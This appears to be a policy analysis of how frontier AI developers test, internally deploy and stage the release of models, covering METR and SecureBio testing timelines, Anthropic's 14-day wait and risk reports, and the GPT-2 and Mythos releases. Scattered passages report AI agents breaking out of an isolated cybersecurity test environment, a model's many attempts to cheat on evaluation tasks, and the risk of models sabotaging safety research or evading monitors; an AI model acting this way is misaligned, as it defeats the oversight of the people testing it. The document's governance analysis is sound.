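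METR's advice to test earlier makes this harder. Testing earlier means running more checkpoints, some of which will not have finished their training in how to behave. Tests that measure what the model can do will also run without the product's safeguards. A developer that takes the advice needs secure test environments months before its product is finished.

### How companies use unreleased models

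In a test, a developer can at least try to keep a model away from anything valuable, but in internal deployment, staff give the model access to real systems. Much of its work there is AI research. AI companies have for years used models to make calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code that filters training data, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

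Tech Trenches notes that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026. In the autumn of 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025 (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's use of AI. METR found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

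A model that helps build its successor can affect the public even if it is never released to customers. If it writes flawed training code or sabotages a safety experiment, the damage may reach customers through a later model that passed its own tests.

A model's launch date is a poor guide to when internal use begins. Anthropic's staff started using Claude Mythos on 24 February 2026, and four months later the company still had not released it to the public, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*. A company that withholds a model from customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September, must still decide whether its own staff may use it.

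The AI Futures Notes post argues that delaying only the launch may do more harm than good. While the public waits, the company can use the model to develop a stronger one. If the first model has harmful goals, it may pass them on to the second before outsiders have seen either. The wider the gap between internal and public models, the less society understands about the newest AI and the fewer people can use it to defend themselves. The post tentatively recommends that companies delay a launch only if they also slow down development and internal use. For models that can almost automate AI research, it even suggests releasing them to the public before using them for that research.

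The post also gives reasons to delay a launch. Delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, because fewer people can use the model to plan an attack. A launch also lets competitors use the model to speed up their research, which the author considers perhaps its biggest drawback. And companies can learn about a model's behaviour by using it themselves, although the author would prefer them to start with less sensitive work than AI research. The case for an early launch depends heavily on how dangerous the model is when customers use it. About a month before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, the author judged the risk of catastrophe from models like Mythos to be quite low.

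In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, surveyed OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind about internal use. It asked whether outsiders had finished their safety tests before or after broad internal deployment, and recorded three answers. One company said before, another said after, and a third said that some tests had been completed beforehand, covering offensive cyber skills, scheming and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances).

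The companies' rules for internal use varied just as much. One had no formal risk management for internal use, while another required the same effort as for an external release. OpenAI replied that a model at the Critical level, or likely to reach it, would need extra safeguards during development whether or not the company released it. OpenAI also said it had no such model, which remained true until Astra.

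The institute also asked about particular safeguards. Two companies restricted access to helpful-only models, and one of them also kept records of all internal use for at least 30 days. None of the companies selected the options for analysing all internal use for abnormal activity or for monitoring it live. OpenAI has since introduced live monitoring of internal work in which Astra uses tools, so the answers on live monitoring are out of date. The companies were also reporting their own requirements, which is weaker evidence than a check of what staff did.

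A company's main risk process may still cover internal use only in part. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally, but it applies to internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. That would cover agents like those in the Hugging Face incident, but not an employee who misuses a model. Outsiders can learn more from risk reports that cover unreleased models, though these reports don't stop anyone from using a model.

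### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Global News reported that Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it. He argues that even a short delay prevents Anthropic from immediately using a new model to develop the next one.

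The rule exempts research on alignment, security and safety, so staff can use the 14 days to test the model and work on its safeguards. As Amodei words it, the rule also does not restrict other internal work, such as writing code for products. It addresses the danger that a model nobody yet understands will help to shape its successor. A rule like this would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because it does not restrict what happens during a cybersecurity test or during training, when OpenAI's agents first began to misbehave.

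The wait would have a fairly small direct effect on research progress. If Anthropic trained four such models in a year, its researchers would go without the newest one for a total of 56 days. They would lose less than 56 days of progress, because the previous model would still speed up their work.

Häggström objects that 14 days is far too short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic can no longer stop its own AI. Even if all progress ceased during each wait, the delays would add up to only 84 days. He also criticises Amodei for recommending that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days while refusing to adopt one alone. In his view, a company on course for disaster should stop, whatever its competitors do.

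In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that companies should slow down enough to develop AI safely, but that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. Häggström's calculation is a strong argument that the wait would not postpone powerful AI by much. It is less useful for judging whether 14 days is long enough to find a problem before the model starts work on its successor. The record on that question is mixed. An OpenAI team saw agents breaking the rules about two weeks after the first note in May, but the company took until July to understand how serious it was.

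Another problem, according to Tech Trenches, is that nobody outside Anthropic has to check how it handles the wait. The company decides which work counts as safety research and which as capability research, though the same experiment can often serve both. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge the difference, but Anthropic has not promised to publish a log of how it uses the model during the 14 days. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei himself warns against treating self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. METR has assessed Anthropic's models and safety practices since October, so an outsider with the right access could do the checking if Anthropic agreed.

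Anthropic also postponed pretraining for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the weights and improve the models' alignment (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). This is close to METR's advice to secure the weights before building anything more powerful. Amodei said that no incident had forced the delay. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and it also pushed back the full internal deployment of another frontier model.

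Amodei considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches replies that outsiders never saw the original date and will not see the day training starts. The blogger still believes Anthropic postponed something, because the prospectus for its stock market listing mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

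### Fixed periods and their incentives

The 14-day wait is one version of a general rule that every new model must wait a fixed number of days before staff may use it. The rule is simple to audit because an inspector needs to know only when training ended and when staff first used the model for the work in question. Managers also can't shorten the wait when a competitor launches a product. But the days pass whether or not anyone tests the model, and a harmless model has to wait as long as a dangerous one.

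A company can also adapt to the rule in ways that defeat its purpose, depending on when the period begins. If it begins when training ends, staff may be free to use late checkpoints while training continues, and the company has a reason to delay declaring training finished. If each checkpoint has its own period, the company has a reason to submit fewer checkpoints.

Suppose a developer saves a usable checkpoint every week for ten weeks, and must test a checkpoint and then wait 14 days before staff can use it. The easiest way to comply is to keep staff off the first nine and test only the last. That is safer in one respect, since fewer untested versions are in use. But testers see only one version, perhaps just before launch, and can't give an early warning like the one Apollo gave Anthropic about Claude Opus 4. A regulator could avoid this by requiring tests at set points during training,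 whether or not staff want to use those checkpoints.

### Safety cases for training and internal use

A developer could also be required to justify each step with a safety case before taking it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used such structured arguments, but that the debate about how to apply them to frontier AI is young. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, where development includes designing, training and fine-tuning the system and applying safeguards to it. Safety cases can also inform decisions about internal use.

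The developer would need a different argument for a training run than for a product, because how well the finished model refuses customers' requests matters little at this stage. The developer might argue that the model will be too weak to do serious damage. If it can't make that case, it would have to show that the test environment will contain the model, that monitors will catch misbehaviour in time, and that thieves can't reach the weights.

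Unlike a fixed wait, a safety case has no set length. A weak model might need only a short one, and a dangerous model might never get one that holds up. But this flexibility also lets managers accept a poor argument to keep to the launch schedule. The developer also has to rely on forecasts, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. If the model is more capable than expected, the case may already be wrong halfway through training.

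A safety case for the ExploitGym tests would probably have relied on isolation, since OpenAI regarded the environment as highly isolated. By late May, one of the company's teams had seen evidence that it wasn't. The safety case would have protected Hugging Face only if that evidence had reached the people responsible for the case and they had then been required to stop the tests until they had a better one.

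## Testing against a launch date and reporting on a fixed calendar

The planned launch date usually limits the time available to gather evidence about a model, whether for a safety case or a system card. This limit is easiest to see with outside testers, because some publish the dates on which they received a model and reported back. A developer's own staff can start earlier, on checkpoints that outsiders never see.

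### How long outside testers have

In November 2025 METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, and kept a dated log. OpenAI gave METR an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November it told METR to treat the 7 November checkpoint as final. On 12 November it warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. METR describes the evaluation as taking two weeks, but it had only two days between the warning and the preliminary report, and all its published results for the final model date from after the warning.

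The table below compares this case with others. SecureBio published the dates of its work on GPT-5.5, and the launch date comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The dates for o1-preview, GPT-5 and the three Claude models come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. These dates are less certain, because an AI model did the research and miclchen only spot-checked it. AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.

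| Model | Outside tester | Access began | Tests ended or first findings | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | METR | 3 September 2024 | 9 September | 12 September |
| GPT-5 | METR | 10 July 2025 | 1 August | 7 August |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI | 22 September 2025 | – | 29 September |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 4 November 2025 | 14 November | Later in November |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI | 13 November 2025 | 20 November | 24 November |
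| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | 24 January 2026 | No formal assessment | 5 February |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 April 2026 | 9 April | 23 April |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | – | Three days of access | 3 September 2026 |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods, as miclchen notes. METR had 17 business days from first access to first findings for GPT-5, and 9 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for 6 business days.

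Testing periods seem to have been longer in the past. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its launch in March 2023, and outsiders had access to versions of GPT-4o for roughly two and a half months before its release. But those figures cover whole testing programmes, in which one expert may have worked for only a few days, so they exaggerate the decline. For many other models, nobody has published how long outside tests lasted, and the known cases may not be typical. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol and SecureBio's summary of its own tests on that model omit the dates of their access.

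The time between the findings and the launch also limits how a company can respond. METR gave OpenAI its first results on GPT-5 six days before the launch. In six days a company can tighten a filter or postpone the release, but it could hardly retrain the model and have outsiders test it again.

### What fits in a week or two

A well-prepared team can do a lot in eight days. SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 on four sets of biology questions, each at least ten times, and on two sets of practical tasks that required software tools. Three of its scientists also spent about 22 hours in total questioning the model by hand. On a test of practical virology, the later of two checkpoints scored 52.0%, better than every human expert who had taken it.

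SecureBio could work this quickly because it mostly used tests it had already built. It did not systematically try to bypass the safeguards, so it remained unsure whether a determined user could. OpenAI had switched off its biology filters for the tests, but the model itself still refused many of the protein-design tasks, leaving too few results for firm conclusions. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol a few months later, it also received a helpful-only version.

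Safeguards are particularly hard to test before a launch because developers may still be changing them. AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. OpenAI said it had addressed the weakness and that other outside testers had confirmed the launch version blocked every serious cybersecurity jailbreak they had verified. AISI could not properly test the final version itself.

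One outside test of the next model's safeguards came after the first customers had access. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to selected organisations on 26 June 2026, and SecureBio then tested how well it told dangerous biology requests from harmless ones. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of the high-risk requests, while the best models refuse more than 90%. Waiting allowed SecureBio to test the safeguards customers were using, but the result came too late to affect the decision to give those customers access.

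New experiments take longer than repeats of old ones. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch and a second checkpoint two days later. Apollo expected the experiments it wanted to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment.

A developer can make up for some of the missing time with computing power. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and it planned to continue after the release. About 4,200 chips could run for that many hours in a week. But more chips would not shorten a trial in which novices spend weeks learning laboratory work.

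More time alone would not answer every question either. METR (2026) found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If later models misbehave less, METR would want to know whether they have improved or learned to evade OpenAI's monitors. It thinks testers could not establish this through traditional pre-deployment testing, because they would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

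### The week Anthropic added for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

A launch date can move when testers need more time. In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company was about to release, might help people make biological weapons. According to Infobae, a news site relaying Bloomberg's reporting, Amodei was under pressure because competitors were hurrying out their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed for rigorous tests.

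The tests had to determine Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safety level under Anthropic's policy. A level 2 model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but not reliably or in more detail than an internet search. A level 3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use one. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached level 3, Anthropic would have had to strengthen its security and block dangerous answers. If Anthropic could not do so immediately, the policy called for a stopgap, such as deliberately weakening the model or postponing the release.

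After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision to delay painful because of market pressure.

The delay is good evidence that a safety team can hold up a launch, even at an awkward moment for the company. But it was short and ended with the result Anthropic's business needed, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic would have waited three months for a slower test, or how it would have acted on a bad result. The case also shows how late a serious concern can arise. If the team had reached the same question a month earlier, it might have answered it without delaying the launch.

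### Greenblatt's argument against the launch as a deadline

In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued that companies should not have to meet new safety requirements before each launch. He was writing mainly about transparency (what companies should disclose and when), but he thought the argument also applied to other safety requirements and to voluntary practices. He understood why people would tie new requirements to launches, since companies already test their models and publish system cards then.

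His first objection was that the work would be rushed. Companies are in a great hurry to release models, and a release is already complicated. If one more task can block it, staff will come under heavy pressure to finish that task on time, even if its quality suffers. They will also work inefficiently, because they have to fit the task into a few weeks.

System cards offer some evidence of this. On 9 September 2026, six days after Astra's launch, OpenAI expanded its system card's section on the limits of its behavioural tests, adding that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. A company should correct its documents, and later additions are not proof of haste. But anyone who chose to use Astra based on the original card did so without the fuller warning.

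Greenblatt also thought that most of the risk from AI probably comes from use inside the company. By launch, staff have very likely been using the model for a while, and it may already have been stolen. A requirement that applies only at launch does little to reduce either danger. It may also lead people to think that nothing before launch is dangerous. Greenblatt worried that even people who know better would start to act as if this were true, because all their safety procedures would concern the release.

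A company may also never release a model, and a requirement triggered by release would then never apply to it. Greenblatt thought this would matter especially if a company's internal models became far more capable than its public ones, for instance by more than a year of progress at the 2025 rate. It would matter even more if the internal models were capable enough that engineers at AI companies mostly managed teams of AI agents.

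He preferred that companies report every quarter, but thought a deadline some time after each launch, such as a month, would also be a substantial improvement. For unreleased models, he suggested a rule that would apply to any model that was clearly more capable than the public ones and that staff had used for longer than a set period. The company could describe the model in its next quarterly report. It might also have a few months' grace, so that it would not have to reveal its product plans.

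Requiring reports before internal use would address the danger more directly, but Greenblatt opposed this for now. The rush would get worse, because companies want to use new models immediately. The rule would also become harder to apply as training and internal use grew more complex, and companies would resist disclosing unreleased models.

With quarterly reports, a company may use a new model for weeks before reporting on it. In the meantime, it relies on tests of an older model as evidence about the new one. Anthropic's policy at the time already allowed a similar delay in security. The company had to strengthen its protection of a model's weights once tests showed a dangerous level of capability, but it had to run those tests only before release.

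Greenblatt accepted such a gap provided that progress is slow and steady enough and safety measures include a buffer. Today's measures should be good enough for any model that the company has a reasonable chance of training in the next several months, ideally the next six. He thought this buffer would no longer be feasible if AI began to greatly speed up AI research, and that companies would then have to report more often. He also conceded that tying requirements to launches might not be a mistake, since other arrangements could be too hard to establish.

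### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic adopted a similar calendar half a year later. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, also dropped an earlier pledge to pause. The policy committed the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months, as GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic did a trial run in October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published an assessment of misalignment risk from the models it had deployed that summer, together with an independent review by METR. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first in the regular series.

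Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 2026, requires each report to cover all of the company's public models as of a cut-off date no more than 30 days before publication. A report must also cover an internal model if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either through misaligned behaviour or by automating research. Any internal model that carries out large-scale research with full autonomy automatically qualifies.

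Anthropic must produce a separate analysis between reports if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must also do so, and publish within 30 days, if it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater misalignment or research risks than any it has publicly analysed. Each regular report must also review internal deployments since the last report and discuss whether the decisions to deploy still seem reasonable.

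The launch therefore still matters under this policy, although less than before. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic published a separate assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, which rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low but higher than for earlier models. In September, its launch document for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 instead referred to the August risk report for the reasoning on misalignment. Staff did not have to write the whole argument again in the weeks before the launch, which is how a calendar can relieve the rush that Greenblatt described.

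### The August 2026 report and Model 2

The risk report of 14 August 2026 covers events up to 15 July and includes an internal model, called Model 2, that Anthropic had no plans to release. The company told reporters that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains and evaluates without intending to sell them, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Staff nevertheless used it heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation. The public would have learned nothing about Model 2 from a system that examined models only before release.

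Anthropic assessed how capable Model 2 was and whether it made severe harm more likely. It judged the model somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, though the gap was smaller than that between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The results discussed in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* differ on the size of the gain. On an index of general capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which he equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how far the models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. He suspects the index understates Model 2's capability because Anthropic built the model for internal work and did not give it a full range of general skills.

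Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk in high-stakes settings, taking all its models together, from "very low" to "low" because of the recent cybersecurity incidents. It still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. Its most concrete tests of research tasks had become so easy that they could no longer show how much better Model 2 was.

thezvi accepts several of the conclusions but finds some of the arguments weak. Anthropic reasons, for example, that its monitoring of logged transcripts would reveal a badly misaligned model. He replies that the company had failed to notice that models in about 141,000 evaluation runs could reach the open internet, and found out only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to look. He also thinks it odd that the report leaves cyberattacks out of its main threat models. That is a fair criticism, especially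 since cybersecurity incidents were the reason for the higher misalignment rating.

The most useful disclosures were more about how Anthropic ran its systems than about any single model. In May 2025, the company first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. For the next eleven months, it left those classifiers off in 133 million conversations between its contractors and the models, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. The report also disclosed an instance in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored. A test of a new model's capabilities would not reveal either problem.

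All this information reached the public late. A month passed between the cut-off date and publication, and staff had been using Model 2 before that. According to the policy's change log, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report since April 2026. It did not request one for the August report.

### How large a buffer the calendar requires

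METR's time horizon gives a rough estimate of the buffer. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This fell between the predictions of two trends in METR's data, a doubling every seven months and a more recent doubling every four months.

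If horizons double every 120 days, they grow by a factor of 2^(T/120) in T days. On this trend, a model with a 10-hour horizon would be followed by models with horizons of about 17 hours after 90 days and 28 hours after 180.

| Days since the last full assessment | Growth if horizons double every 120 days | Growth if they double every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 90 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
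| 180 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 212 | 3.4 | 2.0 |

The 212 days are roughly the longest wait that Anthropic's calendar allows for an internal model if nothing triggers a separate analysis. Suppose staff begin using a model the day after a report's cut-off date. That report may come out 29 days later, and the next one about 183 days after that.

A company can use these figures to decide when its next safeguards must be ready. Suppose it thinks it will need stronger safeguards once models can complete 20-hour tasks. If it does a full assessment every 90 days, it should have those safeguards ready when the newest model it has assessed can complete tasks of about 12 hours. If it does one every 180 days, it should have them ready at about 7 hours.

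Even that may not be cautious enough, because these figures assume that progress follows the trend. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it forecast how far OpenAI's models might advance over the next six months. It used the upper end of the plausible growth rates and allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had already had a similar model for 60 days. Its worst case was 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured value. A company that wants to be safe in bad cases as well as typical ones should therefore plan for six-month growth by a factor closer to 5 than to 2.8.

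METR later had trouble measuring whether progress had stayed within such a limit. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 depended mainly on how it treated the model's many attempts to cheat. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted them as failures, 71 hours when it left them out and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The lowest figure is below the worst case METR had forecast for April, and the other two are far above it. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

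The calculation also leaves out a lot even when the measurement works. METR's tasks are about software, so they are weak evidence of whether a model can help make a biological weapon or how well its safeguards resist attack. A model fails half its attempts at tasks of the stated length, and the tasks it can complete reliably are much shorter. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 30 minutes. A model with twice the horizon is not twice as dangerous, and it may be no more inclined to misbehave, or much more inclined. Progress can also come in jumps, such as the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which thezvi compares to several release cycles at once. One such jump could use up a buffer based on the average trend.

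### The launch as a reason to finish the tests

Despite Greenblatt's objections, there is a good case for keeping some tests tied to the launch. If a company can't sell a model until the tests are done, every week of delay costs it money, so managers have a reason to give the testers enough staff and computing power. Without that pressure, safety work has to compete with the next product for the same people. Anthropic regards this kind of pressure as one of its policy's past successes. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet tests are an example of how it can work, since a team had a week to answer one question and did so.

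The pressure of a launch date also gives a company a reason to prefer quick tests and to read unclear results favourably. A deadline therefore works best for a test with a definite procedure and a clear standard for passing, such as an attack on the finished safeguards by people who did not build them. It works less well for an open question, such as whether a model would sabotage research, because managers can't know how much work is enough.

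Periodic reports exert much less of this pressure. If Anthropic publishes a report late, it can keep selling its models, and the main harm is to its reputation. The policy also calls for Anthropic to maintain a public roadmap of safety goals, partly to create pressure for work that conflicts with commercial priorities. But as GovAI points out, Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments, although it also says that missing them would reflect poorly on the company.

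So far Anthropic has kept to the calendar, with reports in February and August 2026. The second was frank enough to change the mind of thezvi, who had at first been sceptical of the idea. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had not noticed the eleven-month gap in its classifiers earlier, so the February report can't have accounted for it. These are encouraging signs from a scheme in its first year, but they concern publication, and it is harder to find a decision that a report changed. The gap had ended by April, four months before the public learned of it. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in August but, Axios reported at the time, did not slow development broadly.

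A regulator or a company could restore some of the pressure by making a recent risk report a condition of any launch. For example, a company might be allowed to release a model only if it has published a full report in the last 90 days and the new model is no more capable than the buffer in that report allows. Staff could then do the slow work between launches, while an overdue report would still block sales. At launch, they would have to check that the model is within the buffer and that the finished safeguards work. A model outside the buffer would need its own full assessment.

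Such a rule would depend on a measure of capability that testers can trust, and the estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how unreliable the current measure has become. Testers would also be rushed again whenever a report expired shortly before a planned launch. And a company with an overdue report could keep using a model like Model 2 internally, because it has no sales of that model to lose. To give the company the same incentive to finish the report, the rule would have to suspend some internal use of the model until the report came out.

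## Limited releases between test and product

A limited release gives a developer evidence that its own staff can't provide, while the company can still change its plans. For language models, the practice goes back to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes, measured by number of parameters. It published the smallest version at once and held back the rest because it feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that larger versions tended to write more coherently, so OpenAI wanted to use what it learned from each size when deciding whether to release the next.

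| Published in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from a survey by Cornell University, one of OpenAI's four research partners. The largest model scored only slightly higher than the one before it, which made OpenAI more inclined to publish it. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism, showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda. The partners could study the largest model before its release, either under a non-commercial agreement or through a secure interface, so their findings did not depend on publishing the smaller models first.

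The public stages showed how people used the smaller models. OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. OpenAI found a few explicit plans for misuse but no clear cases of people sharing malicious code. It also saw developers use the model to complete code and correct grammar.

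In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse and published the largest model. But it could see only public discussion, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that skilled groups, such as those backed by states, were much harder to observe. Withholding the model also gave less protection over time. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Other developers published larger models that autumn, and OpenAI completed its plan partly to give the field a full test case.

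Some researchers considered the original decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI began calling it a "staged release" only in May, so it may not have planned all the stages in February. But by August it had said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might change its plan for the largest model.

OpenAI had published the weights, so it could delay the next stage but not undo the previous one. Hosted access avoids this problem as long as the weights stay secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, intending to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

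The term has become vaguer since 2019, when OpenAI released weaker versions of GPT-2 before the strongest. Developers of hosted models now usually give the full model to a few people first or block some functions for most customers.

### How a limited release works

The developer first decides whom to admit. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which gives security professionals advanced cyber capabilities with fewer blocking filters. Security teams apply for one of three tiers, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Vetting is important because it partly replaces the filters.

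The developer then chooses which functions each group can use. In June, for example, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for biology researchers but keep the cybersecurity ones.

The terms also cover data. For its most capable models, Anthropic began keeping all customer traffic for 30 days to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. It promised not to train models on this data, to log any staff access, and to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases. For businesses with strict rules about confidential data, Anthropic has since developed a way to monitor prompts and responses stored on a customer's own systems.

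Finally, the developer needs to know what would lead it to widen or end access. Admitting more people produces more evidence, but Solaiman and colleagues warn that it also makes a leak or theft more likely.

Developers often call a limited release a "preview", a label that can cover three different aims. Each aim requires different users and a different reason to move to the next stage of release.

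| Aim | Suitable users | What to measure | When to widen access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Varied users, including people who try to break the safeguards | New faults and how serious they are | When new faults become rare and the developer has fixed the serious ones |
| Giving defenders a head start | People who maintain important software | Flaws found and repaired | When the most important repairs are in place, or attackers have similar tools anyway |
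| Early sales | Customers willing to pay | Demand, revenue and satisfaction | When the company has enough computing power to serve more customers |

A company can pursue all three aims at once, but they can conflict. Defenders may need the model with its safeguards off, in which case their work provides little evidence of how well the safeguards resist attack. A paying customer may have no reason to look for faults.

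### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The public first heard about Claude Mythos when a misconfigured content system exposed a draft blog post warning of the model's cybersecurity risks, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It published a system card and test results but said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

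In the preceding weeks, the company had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

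Anthropic launched Project Glasswing because it feared that attackers would soon have similar models. The project gave defenders access to the model so that they could find and repair flaws first. Apple, Google, Microsoft and eight other organisations joined as launch partners, and many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, and later extended the project to about 150 more. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and the repairs it could disclose.

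Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, or roughly $2 million for each of the first 50 or so organisations if they shared it equally. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic called this a "gated research preview", but it set commercial prices from the first day. The free credits and the choice of users still suggest that the main aim was to give defenders a head start.

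Anthropic said it would offer models of this class more widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, but it did not set a measurable standard for those safeguards in the announcement. It planned to stage the safeguards as well as the model, trying new ones first on a less dangerous Claude Opus model.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. Glasswing partners received the less restricted configuration, Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the general release followed a model that Anthropic had considered too disruptive for any existing safeguards.

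Fable 5 uses classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts at distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It acknowledged that some of the flagged requests would be harmless, because it had deliberately made the classifiers too broad so that it could release the model sooner.

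Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before the launch. When testers did not try to evade the classifiers, Fable 5 made no progress on their cyberattack tasks. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for rewards and did not find one, but AISI had made progress towards one in a brief testing period.

The price of access fell quickly.

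| Version | Users | Price per million tokens read / written |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Selected organisations | $25 / $125 after free credits |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | General customers | $10 / $50 |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Selected organisations | $10 / $50 |
| Fable 5.2, by November 2026 | General customers | $8 / $40 |
| Mythos 5.2, by November 2026 | Vetted organisations | $8 / $40 |

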